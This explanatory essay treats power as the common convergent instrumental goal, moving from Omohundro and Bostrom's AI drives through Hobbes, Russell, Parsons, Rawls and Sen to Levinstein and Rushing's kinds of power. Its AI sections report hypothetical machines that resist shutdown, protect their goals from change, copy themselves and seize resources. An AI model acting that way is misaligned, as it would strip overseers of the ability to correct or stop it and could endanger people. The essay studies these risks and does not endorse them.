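# Power as a General Means: Keeping Options Open and Gaining Control as the Common Instrumental Goal

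## What are convergent instrumental goals, and why call them all power?

A convergent instrumental goal is something that almost any agent has reason to pursue, whatever its other goals. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to reach some end, such as a person, a company, or a computer program that makes plans. Survival is the usual example, since an agent that no longer exists can do nothing more for its ends. Money and knowledge are other examples. The idea is old in political thought, and since about 2008 it has also been used in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence, where it seems to allow predictions about a machine whose purposes nobody knows. Early writers in that debate listed separate goals. Many later writers treat those lists as descriptions of one goal, which is to gain and keep power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

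### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. One thing can be both. Most people want to be healthy because illness gets in the way of their plans, and also because being well is pleasant.

A woman who has not decided what to do next year might study in another country, join her sister abroad, or open a bakery in her home town. Even before she decides, she has reason to look after her health, keep her savings and renew her passport. The savings would pay for tuition, a flight and a deposit, or an oven. A stranger who knew nothing about her plans could guess that she would rather not lose her savings.

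The passport helps with only two of her three plans, since it does nothing for the bakery. Convergence comes in degrees, and a convergent goal is one that is useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, but not necessarily for all of them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asked how anyone could predict the behaviour of a machine far more intelligent than a human. If its designers are competent, one can look at the goal they meant to give it. If they copied it from a human mind, one can expect it to have inherited some human motives. Where neither helps, one can still work out which intermediate aims would serve nearly any final goal. Bostrom needed this last method because he also held that intelligence and final goals vary independently, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent machine might, for example, care only about counting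 the grains of sand on a beach. If this is right, one cannot infer a machine's final goals from its intelligence, but one may still be able to foresee some of its instrumental goals. Bostrom thought the method would work better for more intelligent machines, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

### What an expected utility maximiser is

The rational agent in much of this literature comes from economics. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent likes more. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An expected utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, or behaves as though it did.

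Suppose the woman assigns a utility of 10 to a thriving bakery, 2 to a failed one, and 6 to life near her sister. If the bakery has a 60 per cent chance of thriving, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so she should open it. Now suppose more savings would get her through a bad first winter and raise that chance to 75 per cent. The expected utility rises to 8.0. She assigned no utility to money itself, so the extra savings are worth 1.2 to her only because they improve the bakery's chances.

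The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility describes how it pursues its ends, but puts no limit on what those ends are. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

Real agents may not fit this description, but the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro has argued that they would come to fit it under pressure. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will travel in a circle, spending time and money without ending up better off by her own standards, and rivals can profit from her confusion. Omohundro concludes that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove such irrationalities where the repair took few enough resources. Bostrom replied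 to a similar argument that an agent who does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. Tarsney is also sceptical of such arguments, but assumes that agents fit the description because that is the standard assumption.

The case for convergent goals does not depend on utility functions. Joseph Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that became a standard statement of the worry about AI. His argument requires only an agent that makes plans using a model of the world, and a model good enough to represent what the agent would gain from, say, more money or computing power.

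### The two original lists

The first list comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He meant to show that a machine with a harmless goal need not be harmless, and he used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In his talk he explained them through a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The paper's abstract, as Omohundro posted it on his own site, gives roughly six:

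- Self-improvement: a better algorithm improves everything the system does afterwards.
- Rational behaviour: a system that states its goals clearly and acts consistently on them wastes less.
- Protection of its utility function: if someone altered the robot to value checkers, it would play less chess.
- Protection of the measure of success: a robot that merely raises its own counter of games won has stopped pursuing chess.
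- Self-protection: a robot that someone has switched off plays no more games.
- Acquiring resources and using them efficiently: space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal.

Omohundro concluded that the chess robot would try to stop its owners from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal what it needed. It would do this without malice, because nothing in its goal counts against these actions and each one helps it play more chess.

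Bostrom's list followed four years later. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that the attainment of certain instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He named five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can act for its goal later.
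- Goal-content integrity, meaning that its final goals stay the same: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project.

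Bostrom presented his list as a development of Omohundro's, but he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. A convergent instrumental goal need not involve any such urge. For example, most people file tax returns, which is instrumentally sensible for nearly all of them because unpaid taxes bring trouble that would interfere with most other aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

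He also attached exceptions to nearly every item. Cognitive enhancement, for example, uses resources and may bring little benefit. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, for which it has little further use. An agent that can consult reliable experts may likewise need little knowledge of its own.

The two lists overlap but do not match. Bostrom gives technology its own entry and has no separate entry for rational behaviour. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later sorted Omohundro's own list into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Protecting the utility function became part of self-protection, because Omohundro considered it the most precious part of the system. Efficiency, which had shared an entry with resources, got its own. Omohundro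 divided the same material in two ways within five years, which suggests that the number of items is partly a matter of convenience and raises the question of what they have in common.

Omohundro and Bostrom both combine two claims that need separate support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), finds both in Bostrom's thesis: that certain things would help agents with many different goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot has no such further concerns, so his argument moves quickly from what would help the robot to what it would do. Calling a goal convergent establishes only that pursuing it would help the agent,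 which gives the agent a reason to pursue it, but other reasons may outweigh that one.

### From a list to a single goal

Each item on Bostrom's list seems to help an agent by leaving it able to do more, so the list may describe one convergent goal under several headings. Survival lets the agent keep acting. More resources let it attempt things it otherwise could not. Better reasoning lets it find and carry out plans it would have missed, and better technology makes new results possible. Even stable final goals seem to fit, if one thinks of the agent's later self as a tool that its present self wants to keep working toward the same goals.

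Carlsmith takes this view. By power he means, roughly, anything that would be useful, in the surroundings in question, to many different agents with many different aims, and he introduces Bostrom's five goals as things that each promote an agent's power to achieve its objectives. Tarsney goes almost as far. He writes that "many if not all" of the proposed goals fall under power-seeking, and adds in a note that one could probably argue the same for every plausible candidate, though he does not make the argument.

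Tarsney observes that the concept of power plays "little explicit role" in the papers of Omohundro and Bostrom. Bostrom's last sentence warns of machines that might turn their intelligence into extreme power and influence, but power is not one of his five goals. Later work made the concept central. Thorstad, for instance, examines a mathematical model that the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which treats power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. The model is meant to show that for most goals, in a certain sense of "most", keeping options open is conducive to power.

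Unlike the lists, the single goal of power explains why each item is on them and gives a way to judge new ones. A passport and a good reputation among one's neighbours are on neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's, but both would count as convergent for the woman with three plans, for the same reason her savings do. However, the claim that every agent has a use for power risks being empty. Carlsmith says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and if power were simply a name for whatever is useful, the claim would be trivially true.

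The word "power" has other drawbacks. People associate power-seeking with greed, ambition and often rule over others, but a person who renews her passport to keep the option of travelling shows none of these. Carlsmith suggests that one can think of power in terms of the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome the agent prefers. He remarks that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations than "power-seeking", but he keeps the harsher term. His choice is understandable, because a machine might seek options that people would very much like it not to have, such as extra copies of itself or a way around the off switch, and "options-seeking" makes these sound merely prudent.

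"Options-seeking" also covers only half of the idea. An option is an outcome, or a set of chances of outcomes, that an agent could bring about from its current position. An agent keeps its options open by choosing so that as many useful ones as possible remain available later. Control is the degree to which the outcome depends on the agent's choice rather than on chance or what others do. Someone who gains in one often gains in the other, as when the woman inherits money, but not always. Suppose that eight foreign universities admit students by lottery, and that she may enter any one of the draws. She has eight options but very little control over where she will be next year. If she spends all her savings on a shop for the bakery, she gives up options, including the universities, but gains control because no landlord can put her out of the shop. If she waits instead, she keeps her money and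 her three plans but has less control, because somebody else may buy the shop.

What does it mean to be able to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and can anyone measure that ability? Do survival, knowledge, resources and stable goals always add to it? When does power over the world become power over other people? When would a rational agent do better to give up options or not seek power? Do the AI systems that researchers have tested seek power?

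## How did Hobbes and later political theorists describe power as a means to any end?

Political theorists used the idea of a general means long before anyone listed convergent instrumental goals. People in one society want very different things, so a theorist trying to explain their conflicts, or to divide goods fairly among them, cannot start by settling what a good life is. It helps to find something they all want because it serves their other aims. In *Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1651) treated power as such a means.

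### Hobbes on power and security

Hobbes defined a person's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". An apparent good is something that seems good to the person who wants it, so the definition covers the means to a quiet farm as well as to a throne.

Hobbes divided these means by their origin. Natural power consists of outstanding qualities of body or mind, such as strength, good looks, prudence and eloquence. People acquire instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, through those qualities or by luck, and can use them to acquire more. He thought that power tends to increase as it goes, like a heavy body that moves faster the further it travels.

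Most of the items on Hobbes's list work through other people. Having friends or servants is power because it adds their strength to one's own. A reputation for power is also power because it attracts people who need protection. Riches are power if their owner is generous and so wins friends, but a rich miser attracts envy and becomes a target. Hobbes rated the sciences as a small power because few people can recognise them in anyone. He rated fortification and the making of war engines higher because everyone can see their use in defence. The value of a person's power also changes with the times, so an able commander is valued more in war and an honest judge more in peace. Hobbes's definition is therefore general, but what counts as power depends on where a person lives and among whom.

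In the next chapter, Hobbes claimed that people in general have a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. He argued that even people who do not hope for greater delight, and who could be content with moderate power, seek more because they cannot otherwise secure the means to live well that they already have.

This argument rests on Hobbes's view of happiness. He held that no final aim would leave a person satisfied once she reached it. People go on desiring one thing after another for as long as they live, so they want to make sure they can satisfy their future desires as well as enjoy things now. A person who thinks ahead needs means for desires she does not yet have, and she can lose those means or have them taken by others. More means would help her protect what she has, but she would then have to protect those too. Because she never has enough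 to be safe, her desire for power is restless even if her tastes are modest.

Hobbes argued in a later chapter that people threaten one another because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with allies. Anyone who plants, builds or occupies a good piece of land can expect others to join forces and take it, and perhaps his life as well. The invaders then face the same danger from somebody else. Hobbes called the resulting distrust "diffidence". He thought the most reasonable response was to strike first and master as many people as possible, until nobody else was strong enough to be dangerous. He added that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who would happily live "within modest bounds" must then increase their power too, because they would not survive for long by only defending themselves.

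*The Appearance of Power in Hobbes' Leviathan*, by Robison, reports that Gregory Kavka, a political philosopher who interpreted Hobbes through rational choice theory, called these two types dominators and moderates. A moderate usually cannot tell which of his neighbours are dominators. Suppose a farmer has ten neighbours, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being a dominator. The chance that at least one of them is a dominator is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The farmer has good reason to arm himself, and neighbours who see him do it have reason to think that he may be a dominator, so all eleven could end up armed even if they are all moderates.

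Hobbes wrote only that greed is "not always" why people seek more power, so he did not rule it out. He had come closer to blaming it in *The Elements of Law* (1640), where he observed that people's appetite grows as they gain riches, honours or other power, and that those who reach the top in one kind of power turn to another. His examples were the Roman emperors Nero, who took up music and poetry, and Commodus, who wanted to be a gladiator.

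Interpreters disagree about why Hobbes thought people strive for power, and Robison cites two of them. Leo Strauss thought that Hobbes saw an irrational striving after power as the natural human appetite. David Gauthier derived the striving from the need to stay alive in a world where no finite amount of power guarantees success. The explanation in *Leviathan* fits Gauthier's reading better, because it would apply even to a person who took no pleasure in power.

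If the argument depends on insecurity, it weakens where people are safe, as Hobbes himself concluded. He wrote that people who love ease, fear death or want leisure for study are inclined to obey a common power, even though they give up the protection they might have won by their own efforts. Needy and hardy men, and those ambitious for military command, tend instead to prolong wars, like card players with a bad hand who hope for a new shuffle. Hobbes's argument implies that nearly everyone wants to secure the means to live well. Gathering power for oneself is only one way to do this, and it makes most sense where nobody else offers reliable protection. Even there it can fail. In Gauthier's view, when people all strengthen themselves to avoid defeat, the resulting race ensures that most of them are defeated.

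### Can everyone have more power at once?

On Hobbes's account in the *Elements*, people cannot all gain power at the same time, even though power is a means to whatever each of them wants. He wrote that one man's power resists and hinders another's, and that power is therefore nothing more than "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. In modern terms this makes power zero-sum, so one person's gain is always an equal loss for others.

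Hobbes recognized that the usefulness of a person's abilities can depend on how they compare with other people's. Sandra Field (2014), in *Hobbes and the Question of Power*, illustrates this with two people racing to grab an apple. The faster runner gets it, and the slower runner's speed is of no use to her, however fast she would look on her own. Field argues that even in the *Elements*, Hobbes usually kept the word "power" for people's faculties themselves and used the comparison between them to explain who prevails. On this reading, the slower runner still has the power to run, even though she can't get the apple.

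The political scientist James Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes*, began from the mismatch between the two definitions. If power is a present means to some future good, one person's gain does not logically have to come at another's expense. Whether it does depends on what people want and how they get others to cooperate.

Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence, which makes people fight for safety, and glory. Read began with glory, by which Hobbes meant the pleasure of thinking oneself more powerful than a rival. Glory is zero-sum by definition, since two rivals cannot both be superior. Wealth is only partly zero-sum, because a person can acquire it by farming and trade as well as by robbing a neighbour. Both sides can gain safety together, so long as both really want peace. Hobbes admitted that people sometimes fight for the pleasure of it, but he thought they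 fight mainly to preserve themselves. Most of them could therefore gain together if they could trust one another. In the state of nature, Hobbes's name for life without a government, people cannot trust one another, so everyone acts as though another's gain were his own loss, and nearly everyone ends up with less power.

Read found that the zero-sum idea returns in another form once a sovereign brings peace. Hobbes defined a command as requiring the hearer to act for no reason other than the speaker's will, whereas somebody who persuades must appeal to the hearer's own benefit. He also held that anyone able to limit a king's power would be the king's superior. The sovereign's right to command is thus zero-sum, because the sovereign can have it only if subjects give up the right to govern themselves. But subjects keep their muscles, brains and property, and Hobbes thought that a monarch's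 riches come only from the riches of his subjects. Read compared this to a bank, where the same money counts once as the depositors' and again as the bank's loans, although Hobbes's subjects can never withdraw their deposit. He concluded that Hobbes's theory is zero-sum for the artificial power of command but not for people's natural power to achieve their ends. Still, he doubted whether someone who has truly handed over the right to govern himself has any power left, however much he benefits.

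Field thinks that by the time of *Leviathan* Hobbes had also changed his mind about where power comes from. In the *Elements*, a person's wealth or friends mattered mainly as signs or products of natural faculties. In *Leviathan* they are powers in their own right, and so is an unearned reputation. A sovereign the people have chosen may be no stronger than anyone else, but his judges and soldiers obey him because each expects the others to obey. This shared expectation is as real a power as a conqueror's army. But it is fragile, because anyone who suspects the others are about to desert has reason to desert too.

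The zero-sum claim seems right about competition but wrong about means in general. Suppose the woman from the previous section who may open a bakery has savings of 40,000 euros, a rival baker has 50,000, and both want the only vacant shop in town. If everyone's savings doubled, her rival would still outbid her. But both of them could afford a better oven or a year abroad, as long as prices did not rise. Her money gives her power in both cases, but her rival's savings matter only in the bidding for the shop.

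### Russell and Parsons on power in general

Hobbes listed many sorts of power without asking whether they had a common measure. In *Power, a new social analysis*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) set out to make power the basic concept of social science, as energy is in physics. Just as energy can take the form of heat or motion, he wrote, power can take the form of wealth, armaments, civil authority or influence on opinion. He thought that none of these is the source of the others, so studying only one, such as wealth, gives an incomplete account. He held that the laws of how societies change apply to power in general, not to any one of its forms.

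Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects", which let him compare amounts of it. If two men have similar desires and one achieves everything the other does and more, the first has more power. But if two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one succeeds only at painting and the other only at becoming rich, Russell saw no way to tell which has more power. He still thought it easy to say, roughly, that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few.

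The analogy with energy therefore has limits. Physicists can measure heat and motion in the same unit, and when one turns into the other the total stays the same. Russell had no such unit for power. A general who seizes a television station has turned armaments into influence on opinion, but nobody can say how much influence is equal to a given amount of military force, and his total power may have increased or decreased.

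Russell's definition also has difficulty with unused power. Taken literally, it implies that a rich woman who spends nothing has no power because she produces no effects, although most people would say she has a great deal in reserve. Hobbes's definition handles unused power more easily because it refers to a person's present means rather than to results, although he made an exception for riches without generosity. Contented people are another problem for Russell's definition, since someone who wants only to sit in the sun, and does so, achieves everything he intends. Russell avoided calling him powerful by comparing only people with similar desires, but this excludes most pairs of people from comparison.

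Money is a closer model for a general means, and the American sociologist Talcott Parsons adopted it in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963). People accept banknotes, which they cannot eat or wear, because they expect others to accept them in exchange for almost anything. Parsons thought that power plays a similar part in organisations and governments. He defined power more narrowly than the ability to bring about outcomes. For him it was a general capacity to make sure that people meet binding obligations, where the obligations serve the goals of the whole group and those who refuse can expect penalties. A tax office need not offer each citizen something in return for each payment, just as a shopper with money need not find a baker who wants her old coat. Someone who only threatens people with a gun does not have power in this sense, because his victims are under no obligation to him.

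Parsons used the comparison with money to attack the assumption that a society has a fixed amount of power. A bank that holds 100 euros in deposits may keep 20 and lend out 80. The depositors still count 100 euros as their own, and the borrowers have 80 euros to spend. This works so long as the depositors trust the bank and do not all ask for their money at once. In the same way, a government with the confidence of its voters can take on large projects that require millions of people to comply, although it could never force them all at once. For Parsons, physical force stood behind power as gold once stood behind money. If confidence fails, the government may have to resort to force, much as a bank in a panic must pay out its reserves.

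Power as Parsons described it is thus a feature of any organised group, whatever its goals. But it is much less general than money. A judge's authority lets her send a man to prison but not set the price of bread or choose her neighbour's religion, whereas her salary will buy almost anything on sale. The sociologist Anthony Giddens raised another objection in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968). He found Parsons's account at least as partisan as the zero-sum view it was meant to replace, because Parsons set aside as unimportant most of the points on which the two sides disagreed. A society may well become better at pursuing its common goals while some of its members lose their say in choosing them.

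Max Weber, Robert Dahl and Steven Lukes wrote mainly about power over other people, which a later section covers, rather than power as a means to one's own ends.

### Rawls's primary goods

The American philosopher John Rawls used the idea of a general means to work out what a just society would be. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not, or what they would want out of life. Rawls meant this to keep them from bending the rules in their own favour. But people who do not know their own aims seem to have no grounds for preferring one set of rules to another.

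Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance can choose principles of justice without knowing their own aims, because they all want what he called primary goods, things a rational person wants whatever else he wants. He listed rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that go with official positions, income and wealth, and self-respect. He also recognised natural primary goods, such as health and intelligence, but society has less direct influence over these. People behind the veil cannot tell whether they will want a bakery or a life of prayer, but they expect to do better at either with more of the primary goods, so they prefer rules that give them more. Rawls relied on this reasoning when he concluded that inequalities in income and wealth are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, and he used social primary goods to identify who the least advantaged are.

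Rawls anticipated that some people would turn out not to want more of these goods, perhaps for religious reasons. He answered that nobody would have to accept more than they wanted. Someone who does not yet know her aims can therefore safely ask for more and decline it later.

Two critics questioned John Rawls's claim that rational people want primary goods, such as wealth, whatever else they want. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), described a socialist who believes that a good life consists in developing oneself through work, and that wealth beyond a modest amount would harm him. Rules designed for people who always prefer more wealth are not neutral toward his ideal. Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice* (1973), argued that primary goods are not equally useful for all ways of life. They suit someone with individual plans who needs only freedom and money to carry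 them out, but do much less for someone who thinks that people can live well only in a particular kind of society, such as one whose members work together to cultivate higher abilities.

The right to refuse does not fully answer Nagel. A monk can turn down an inheritance, and his wealthy neighbours need not affect him much. But a person whose ideal is a village where everyone shares their property cannot create it by refusing her own share. She needs the others to refuse theirs as well, and neither money nor liberty ensures that they will. Still, her village would need land and tools, and she would want the freedom to persuade people to join her. Primary goods therefore favour some aims over others, as Nagel objects, but they can still be useful for the aims they favour least.

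Rawls changed his position in response. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), and later in *Political Liberalism* (1993), he presented primary goods as the needs of citizens. On this view, citizens have the capacity to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth living for. Primary goods are what they need to develop and use these two capacities over a whole life. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls admitted that the original book had left unclear whether something counts as a primary good because of human psychology alone or also because of a moral ideal of the person, and he chose the second view.

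This reply works, but it makes the claim less general. The earlier version was close to a prediction, since it stated what any rational person would want whatever her aims. The later version concerns what citizens may claim from one another if they regard each other as free and equal. Rawls was no longer trying to prove that a rational agent with no interest in fairness, and no wish ever to reconsider its aims, would want money, though it might.

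### What people can do with their means

Schwartz and Nagel had objected that the same goods serve some ends better than others. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that they also serve some people better than others, even when those people have the same ends. In *Equality of What?*, a 1979 lecture at Stanford University, he considered a disabled man who gets only half as much satisfaction from a given income as someone else does. A utilitarian who wants the largest total satisfaction would give this man less money than others, because money does less for him. Sen thought that was wrong, but he noted that Rawls's theory does not give the man anything extra for his disability either. If he has the same income and liberties as everybody else, he is no worse off by Rawls's measure.

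The two measures can differ widely. For example, two women each receive 2,000 euros a month and want to study at the town library, but one uses a wheelchair and spends 500 euros a month on equipment and transport. An extra 500 euros a month would make up the difference in money, but it would not get her into the library if the only entrance is up a flight of stairs. She needs a ramp to have the same ability to use the library as the other woman.

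Sen concluded that Rawls was too concerned with goods and not enough with what goods do for people. He proposed to compare people by their basic capabilities, such as the ability to move about, get enough to eat, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. How much of this a person can do with a given income depends on health, body size, climate, working conditions and much else. Sen stressed that such differences are common, so his objection covers more than a few unusual cases that a theory of justice could leave until last.

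Rawls replied in *Political Liberalism* that his theory begins with citizens whose abilities lie within a normal range, and that legislators can deal with illness and accident once they know how common these are and what treatment costs. He also wanted a measure that everyone can check, and officials can find out what a person earns much more easily than what she is capable of. Sen acknowledged in the lecture that his approach also needs some way of weighing one capability against another, and that people in different cultures will weigh them differently. This problem resembles the one Russell had with his two artists. Economists have tried to solve part of it by measuring freedom of choice, and the section on measurement covers their work.

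In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished more exactly between having means and being able to act. He argued that power is an ability, and that writers commonly confuse it with its use, which he called the exercise fallacy, or with whatever gives a person the power, which he called the vehicle fallacy. Morriss took both ideas from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who used whisky as an example. Whisky has the power to make people drunk because it contains alcohol, but the alcohol is not itself the power. Whisky has this power even in an unopened bottle, so the power is not the same as anyone's getting drunk.

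Read literally, Russell's definition commits the exercise fallacy, since the rich woman who spends nothing can still buy a house. Treating income as a measure of what a person can do would commit the vehicle fallacy, as the example of the wheelchair user at the library stairs shows. Hobbes is harder to classify. He called power a person's "present means", which seems to equate power with its vehicle, but he also denied that a miser's riches are power, because they do not bring the miser what he wants.

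Morriss also distinguished what a person could do in suitable circumstances from what she can do as things stand, which he called "ableness". A baker in a town without flour still has the ability to bake bread, but she cannot bake any today. Which of the two matters depends on why somebody is asking. A hungry neighbour wants to know whether the baker can make bread today, while someone choosing a business partner may care more about her skill.

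Morriss gave three reasons for wanting to know about power. People need to know what they can do and what others can do to them. They need to know what someone could have done before they blame him for not doing it. And they judge a society partly by how far it enables its members to get what they want. None of these reasons requires Morriss to claim that everyone seeks power. His analysis explains what it is to have power, and a person may have an ability that she never wanted and will never use.

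His distinction also makes power harder to observe. Anyone can count money or watch what a person does, but an unused ability can't be seen directly. Morriss accepted that resources and past actions are often the best evidence available, as long as one remembers that they are only evidence. A bank deciding whether to lend to the woman with the bakery plan will ask about her savings and taste her bread, but it may still misjudge whether she can run a shop.

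## What does it mean to be able to achieve a wide range of goals?

Morriss explained what it is to have a particular ability, such as the ability to bake bread. When writers on AI risk call power a convergent instrumental goal, they usually mean something broader, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This definition leaves open whether the goals are the agent's own or any goals the agent might have had. It also leaves out other people, although the worry about AI is that people would lose control of their future.

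*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "power" in this debate. It examines an argument that starts from the claim that advanced AI systems would seek power and concludes that humanity would lose it. If "power" changes meaning between the starting claim and the conclusion, the argument has a gap.

### Three meanings of power

Resource control is the ability to allocate, withhold and otherwise manage things that are valuable to humanity, such as oxygen, money and lithium. It includes the ability to direct what other people do. The president of the United States, the owner of a national news company and institutions such as the Federal Reserve all have a great deal of it. Levinstein and Rushing count only resources that matter to people. Control of one of Jupiter's moons might be crucial for some unusual goal, but control of all the iron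 on earth would give far more say over what happens to humanity. Someone who could become king of the world but decides not to still has resource control, though less than an actual king, who can direct resources more easily.

An agent has goal-robust power when it is well placed to reach its own goal over the long run, whatever happens on the way. Levinstein and Rushing imagine two people travelling to an airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. Suppose the bus gets through nine times out of ten, and the traveller with money finds a taxi in time in eight out of ten breakdowns. Her chance of reaching the airport is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the other traveller. The money makes her more powerful because she can change her plan when something goes wrong. If the bus never broke down, or if there were no taxis, the money would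 make no difference.

Chess players also seek goal-robust power. Near the end of a game, when few pieces are left, a player can often work out the moves that lead to checkmate. In the opening she cannot look that far ahead, so she tries to control the centre and keep her pieces mobile, because this will help her against most of her opponent's possible replies. A person who wants a sandwich and has bread and cheese in the kitchen needs no such preparation, since she can foresee every step. Goal-robust power is worth having when the goal is distant and things may go wrong along the way, though there are exceptions. Someone who cares mainly about an extreme success may do best with a fragile plan that will probably fail.

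What gives an agent goal-robust power depends on its goal and on its other abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car will not get a commuter to work on time if she cannot drive.

Goal-agnostic power also depends on an observer's beliefs about the agent's goals. An agent has this power if someone who doesn't know its goals would still think it likely to achieve them. The observer can still have some idea of what the agent wants. For example, she may think a stranger is likely to want food or social status, and very unlikely to want the number of carbon atoms on earth to be prime. Two observers with different guesses can therefore disagree about how powerful an agent is even if they agree about everything it can do.

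The traveller's taxi money gives her goal-robust power, since she wants to reach the airport, and also a little goal-agnostic power, since cash would help with many other aims. A prepaid voucher for a taxi to the airport would be just as useful for her journey, but an observer who did not know where she was going would hardly think it made her more powerful. Neither the money nor the voucher gives her noticeable control over resources that humanity depends on. The chess player's control of the centre is narrower still, because it improves her chances against an opponent she cannot predict but is useless once the game ends.

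Levinstein and Rushing also describe a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving important theorems. She needs to stay alive and have enough money for food and shelter. She would cross the street for an extra 10 million dollars, but she might well refuse to spend a large part of her life getting rich. An observer who didn't know her interests would say the money made her much more powerful, because it is useful for so many goals. But for her own goal, most of the benefit comes from the small part that pays for her food and shelter.

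The presidency gives its holder far more resource control than 10 million dollars would. It would also give goal-robust power to someone who wants to cut carbon emissions or change the culture. But the office would distract a person who wants to play professional baseball, and it would ruin the plans of one who wants to avoid reporters. An observer who does not know a person's goals should therefore rate the presidency as giving only moderate goal-agnostic power. Levinstein and Rushing think that most people would accept an easy 10 million dollars, whereas many would avoid becoming president, so the money seems to give more goal-agnostic power than the office.

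### What each kind of power explains

Predicting the behaviour of an agent with unknown goals requires a goal-agnostic notion of power. An observer can be fairly confident that such an agent will try to survive, less confident that it will seek money, and less again that it will seek political office. The accuracy of her forecast depends on how well she guesses the agent's likely goals and what the agent would consider an effective means to them. Tarsney similarly argues that a notion of power meant to predict behaviour without knowledge of an agent's goals cannot depend on those goals, so it cannot be the ability to get what one desires, which is how people sometimes use the word.

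An agent usually has no reason to seek goal-agnostic power as such. The mathematician, for example, does not ask what would be useful to a baseball player. But an agent that does not know what it will want has more reason to seek such power. The woman choosing between a bakery, a foreign university and her sister's town knows little more about her future aims than a stranger would, and the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know even less about theirs. Levinstein and Rushing define goal-robust power for a goal that stays fixed while circumstances change, so their definition does not cover these cases.

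An observer may also want to protect a person's power rather than predict how he will use it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of human power for AI systems to use. The measure is inspired by Sen's work on capabilities and reflects how far people can achieve a wide range of possible goals. An AI system using it needs a model of how people behave given their goals, and a general understanding of how its environment can change. It does not need to know what any particular person wants, which is an advantage if people's goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty.

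Goal-robust power is the kind of power a planning agent would seek. Levinstein and Rushing argue that seeking it takes four abilities. The agent must distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, and judge the strengths and weaknesses of its plans. It must also work backwards from its goal to the conditions that have to hold first, and then from each of those conditions to what it requires in turn. A traveller who thinks this way will notice that the bus and the taxi both depend on the traffic, while the train depends on track maintenance. Taxi money helps her if the bus breaks down but not if the motorway is jammed, so she has reason to carry the train fare too.

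Resource control is the kind of power that threatens people. An AI system with enough of it could direct the future towards its own ends, and humanity would survive only as long as the system allowed. Goal-robust power alone does not imply this; for example, a chess player who takes the centre of the board harms only her opponent's position in the game.

### From robust plans to control over what people need

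Levinstein and Rushing accept that an AI system with goals would seek goal-robust power. But they think that to conclude it would seek resource control, one must also know its goal, what it can already do, and its situation.

Suppose a clever agent wants a Twitter account with at least 100,000 followers. It could first become famous for something else, get rich and pay people to follow it, learn to write cutting and divisive posts, or take over the world and force people to follow it. The best choice depends on the agent's talents and starting point, so an observer who knows only that it wants to succeed robustly cannot tell which one it will choose.

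Levinstein and Rushing's main example is an AI system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. The system has an obvious use for computing power, but they suggest that seizing silicon production and chip factories might be a less robust plan than ensuring that there is an economy able to produce chips, improve their design and survive environmental damage. Or the system might spread hardy microbes through the galaxy to calculate π, because these would be more likely to survive rival machines, aliens or cosmic accidents than a universe full of computer hardware.

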